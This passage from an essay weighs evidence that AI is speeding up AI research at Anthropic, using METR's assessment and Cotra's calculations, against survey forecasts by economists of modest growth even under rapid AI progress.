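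The doubling is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the figure drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Tasks that a computer can grade may also have improved faster than messier work. Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent progress look bigger. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Another METR team, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

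A second line of evidence doesn't use benchmarks. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled how much an Anthropic researcher gets done. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is a strong assumption when code takes almost no effort to write. Kwa notes that colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

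In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster researchers must be working if overall progress has doubled. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

1. AI capabilities depend on training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If computation grows no faster than before, software has to improve by more than twice as fast for the total to improve twice as fast. (If the two had contributed equally, software progress would have to triple.) Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
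2. Better software comes from researchers' labour and from computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, the speed-up in software is the square root of the increase in labour. A two- to threefold speed-up therefore takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the same pace takes more and more labour to sustain. After several months of this, the figure might be around ten times, though Cotra considers it very uncertain.

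Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times. That agrees well, but people judge their own productivity poorly, and the middle step depends heavily on how much experiments matter. If computation had an exponent of two-thirds and labour one-third, the same software speed-up would need 8 to 27 times as much labour.

Cotra concludes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. In 2020, her median date for transformative AI was about 2050. Davidson has also moved towards modelling AI research directly, in the 2026 simulation with Halperin and colleagues.

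Transformative AI looks considerably more plausible than it did in 2020, at least on Karnofsky's definition, which is about automating the work that advances science and technology. AI did very little of that work in 2020, but it now seems to do enough to change the speed of research in at least one field at one company. METR understands, though, that AI can't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without people. Cotra's 2020 definition requires economic growth to become ten times faster, and there is still no sign of that.

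### What economists expect from advanced AI

Karger and colleagues' survey asked directly about advanced AI, unlike the earlier survey of economists about growth to 2100. Open Philanthropy funded the survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, a little above the usual long-run official and private forecasts of 1.7% but far below explosive growth.

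This isn't because the economists expected AI to stall, since they gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person five days. In the rapid scenario, which they gave a 14% chance, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, robots can work in any home or factory, and both are as cheap and reliable as human work.

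The rapid scenario is close to what Davidson says would make explosive growth likely enough to take seriously. When asked to suppose that it happens by 2030, the economists gave a median forecast of 3.5% growth in 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives an 80% interval of 1% to 7%, so they gave growth of 7% or more a chance of roughly one in ten. On a similar condition, Davidson gave growth above 30% a more than one in three chance by 2100, and Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at about 50%. The longer period accounts for some of this gap, but surely not most of it.

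They argued that new technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity, that power plants and chip factories take years to build, that people remain a bottleneck in some sectors, and that populations are ageing. Several economists also pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. That is a weak argument, because the scenario has no precedent either. The argument from delay is stronger, but the delays would have to last from 2030 to 2050, a period throughout which machines could do most jobs as cheaply as people. Growth of 3.5% then seems to require very tight bottlenecks, or governments and voters who block the use of the machines.

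The economists may have had difficulty taking the scenario literally. But many of them study AI and had thought about it more than the economists in the earlier survey, so one can't dismiss their forecasts as ignorance. The AI specialists didn't expect much faster growth either. The experts as a whole forecast growth of about 4% in the rapid scenario.

Karger and colleagues' most useful finding is that the experts' long-run forecasts differ mostly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about the pace of AI progress. Better evidence about AI progress would therefore leave much of the dispute unresolved. For example, an economist who read METR's assessment, published eight months after the survey closed, might raise the 14% to 40% and still forecast growth of 3.5%.

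Estimates from studies of particular tasks are lower still. Karger and colleagues cite one estimate that AI will add 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and others as high as 1.3 points. Even the highest would leave world growth below 5%. Most of these studies consider AI that resembles present systems, so they are weak evidence about the effects of machines that can do all human work.

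### Agreement for other reasons

Fast progress in AI may lead to the same conclusion as the growth argument without supporting that argument. Errors in the figures for ancient output would not affect METR's estimate or Cotra's 2020 forecast. The case for transformative AI in the next decade or two is based on what AI systems do in laboratories, and people can make it today without knowing how fast the world economy grew before 1800.

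The theory behind the growth argument has held up better than the curve. Cotra's calculation models research as growth economists have for decades, as a form of production with labour and computation as inputs and ideas that get harder to find. The ideas feedback loop implies that a technology able to do research should speed up the research that improves it. METR's finding is what one would expect if that loop were starting to close in AI development. It tests the mechanism better than the ancient data could, because one can observe what the AI is doing instead of inferring a cause from population estimates.

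However, a doubling in the pace of research is only one turn of the feedback loop. It shows that AI makes researchers more productive, but not that the resulting progress will double the pace again. An explosion requires the gains to keep feeding back strongly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. On Cotra's own account, the help from AI has to keep increasing just to maintain the current pace. Progress at Anthropic could settle at the faster rate or slow down again. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration over the next year, so the next assessment should be informative. A second doubling without a matching rise in computing power or staff would be much stronger evidence than the first.

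The growth argument was supposed to support the link from AI research to the whole economy, but that link remains untested. Premise 2 is about output, so progress in AI doesn't count as an acceleration until world output itself accelerates. For now, world output is growing at about the same rate as in 2019. If AI does raise growth to 30% a year, the long record of acceleration will look like a better guide than the steady growth of the past century.

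The curve would still be wrong if AI caused a growth explosion in 2047. It projects that output will grow by 9% this year and by more every year after. To get back onto the curve by 2035, the world economy would have to grow by an average of about 16% a year until then. If growth stays near 3% until AI suddenly raises it, the explosion might still come in 2047, but the size of the economy in 2019 will have had very little effect on the date.
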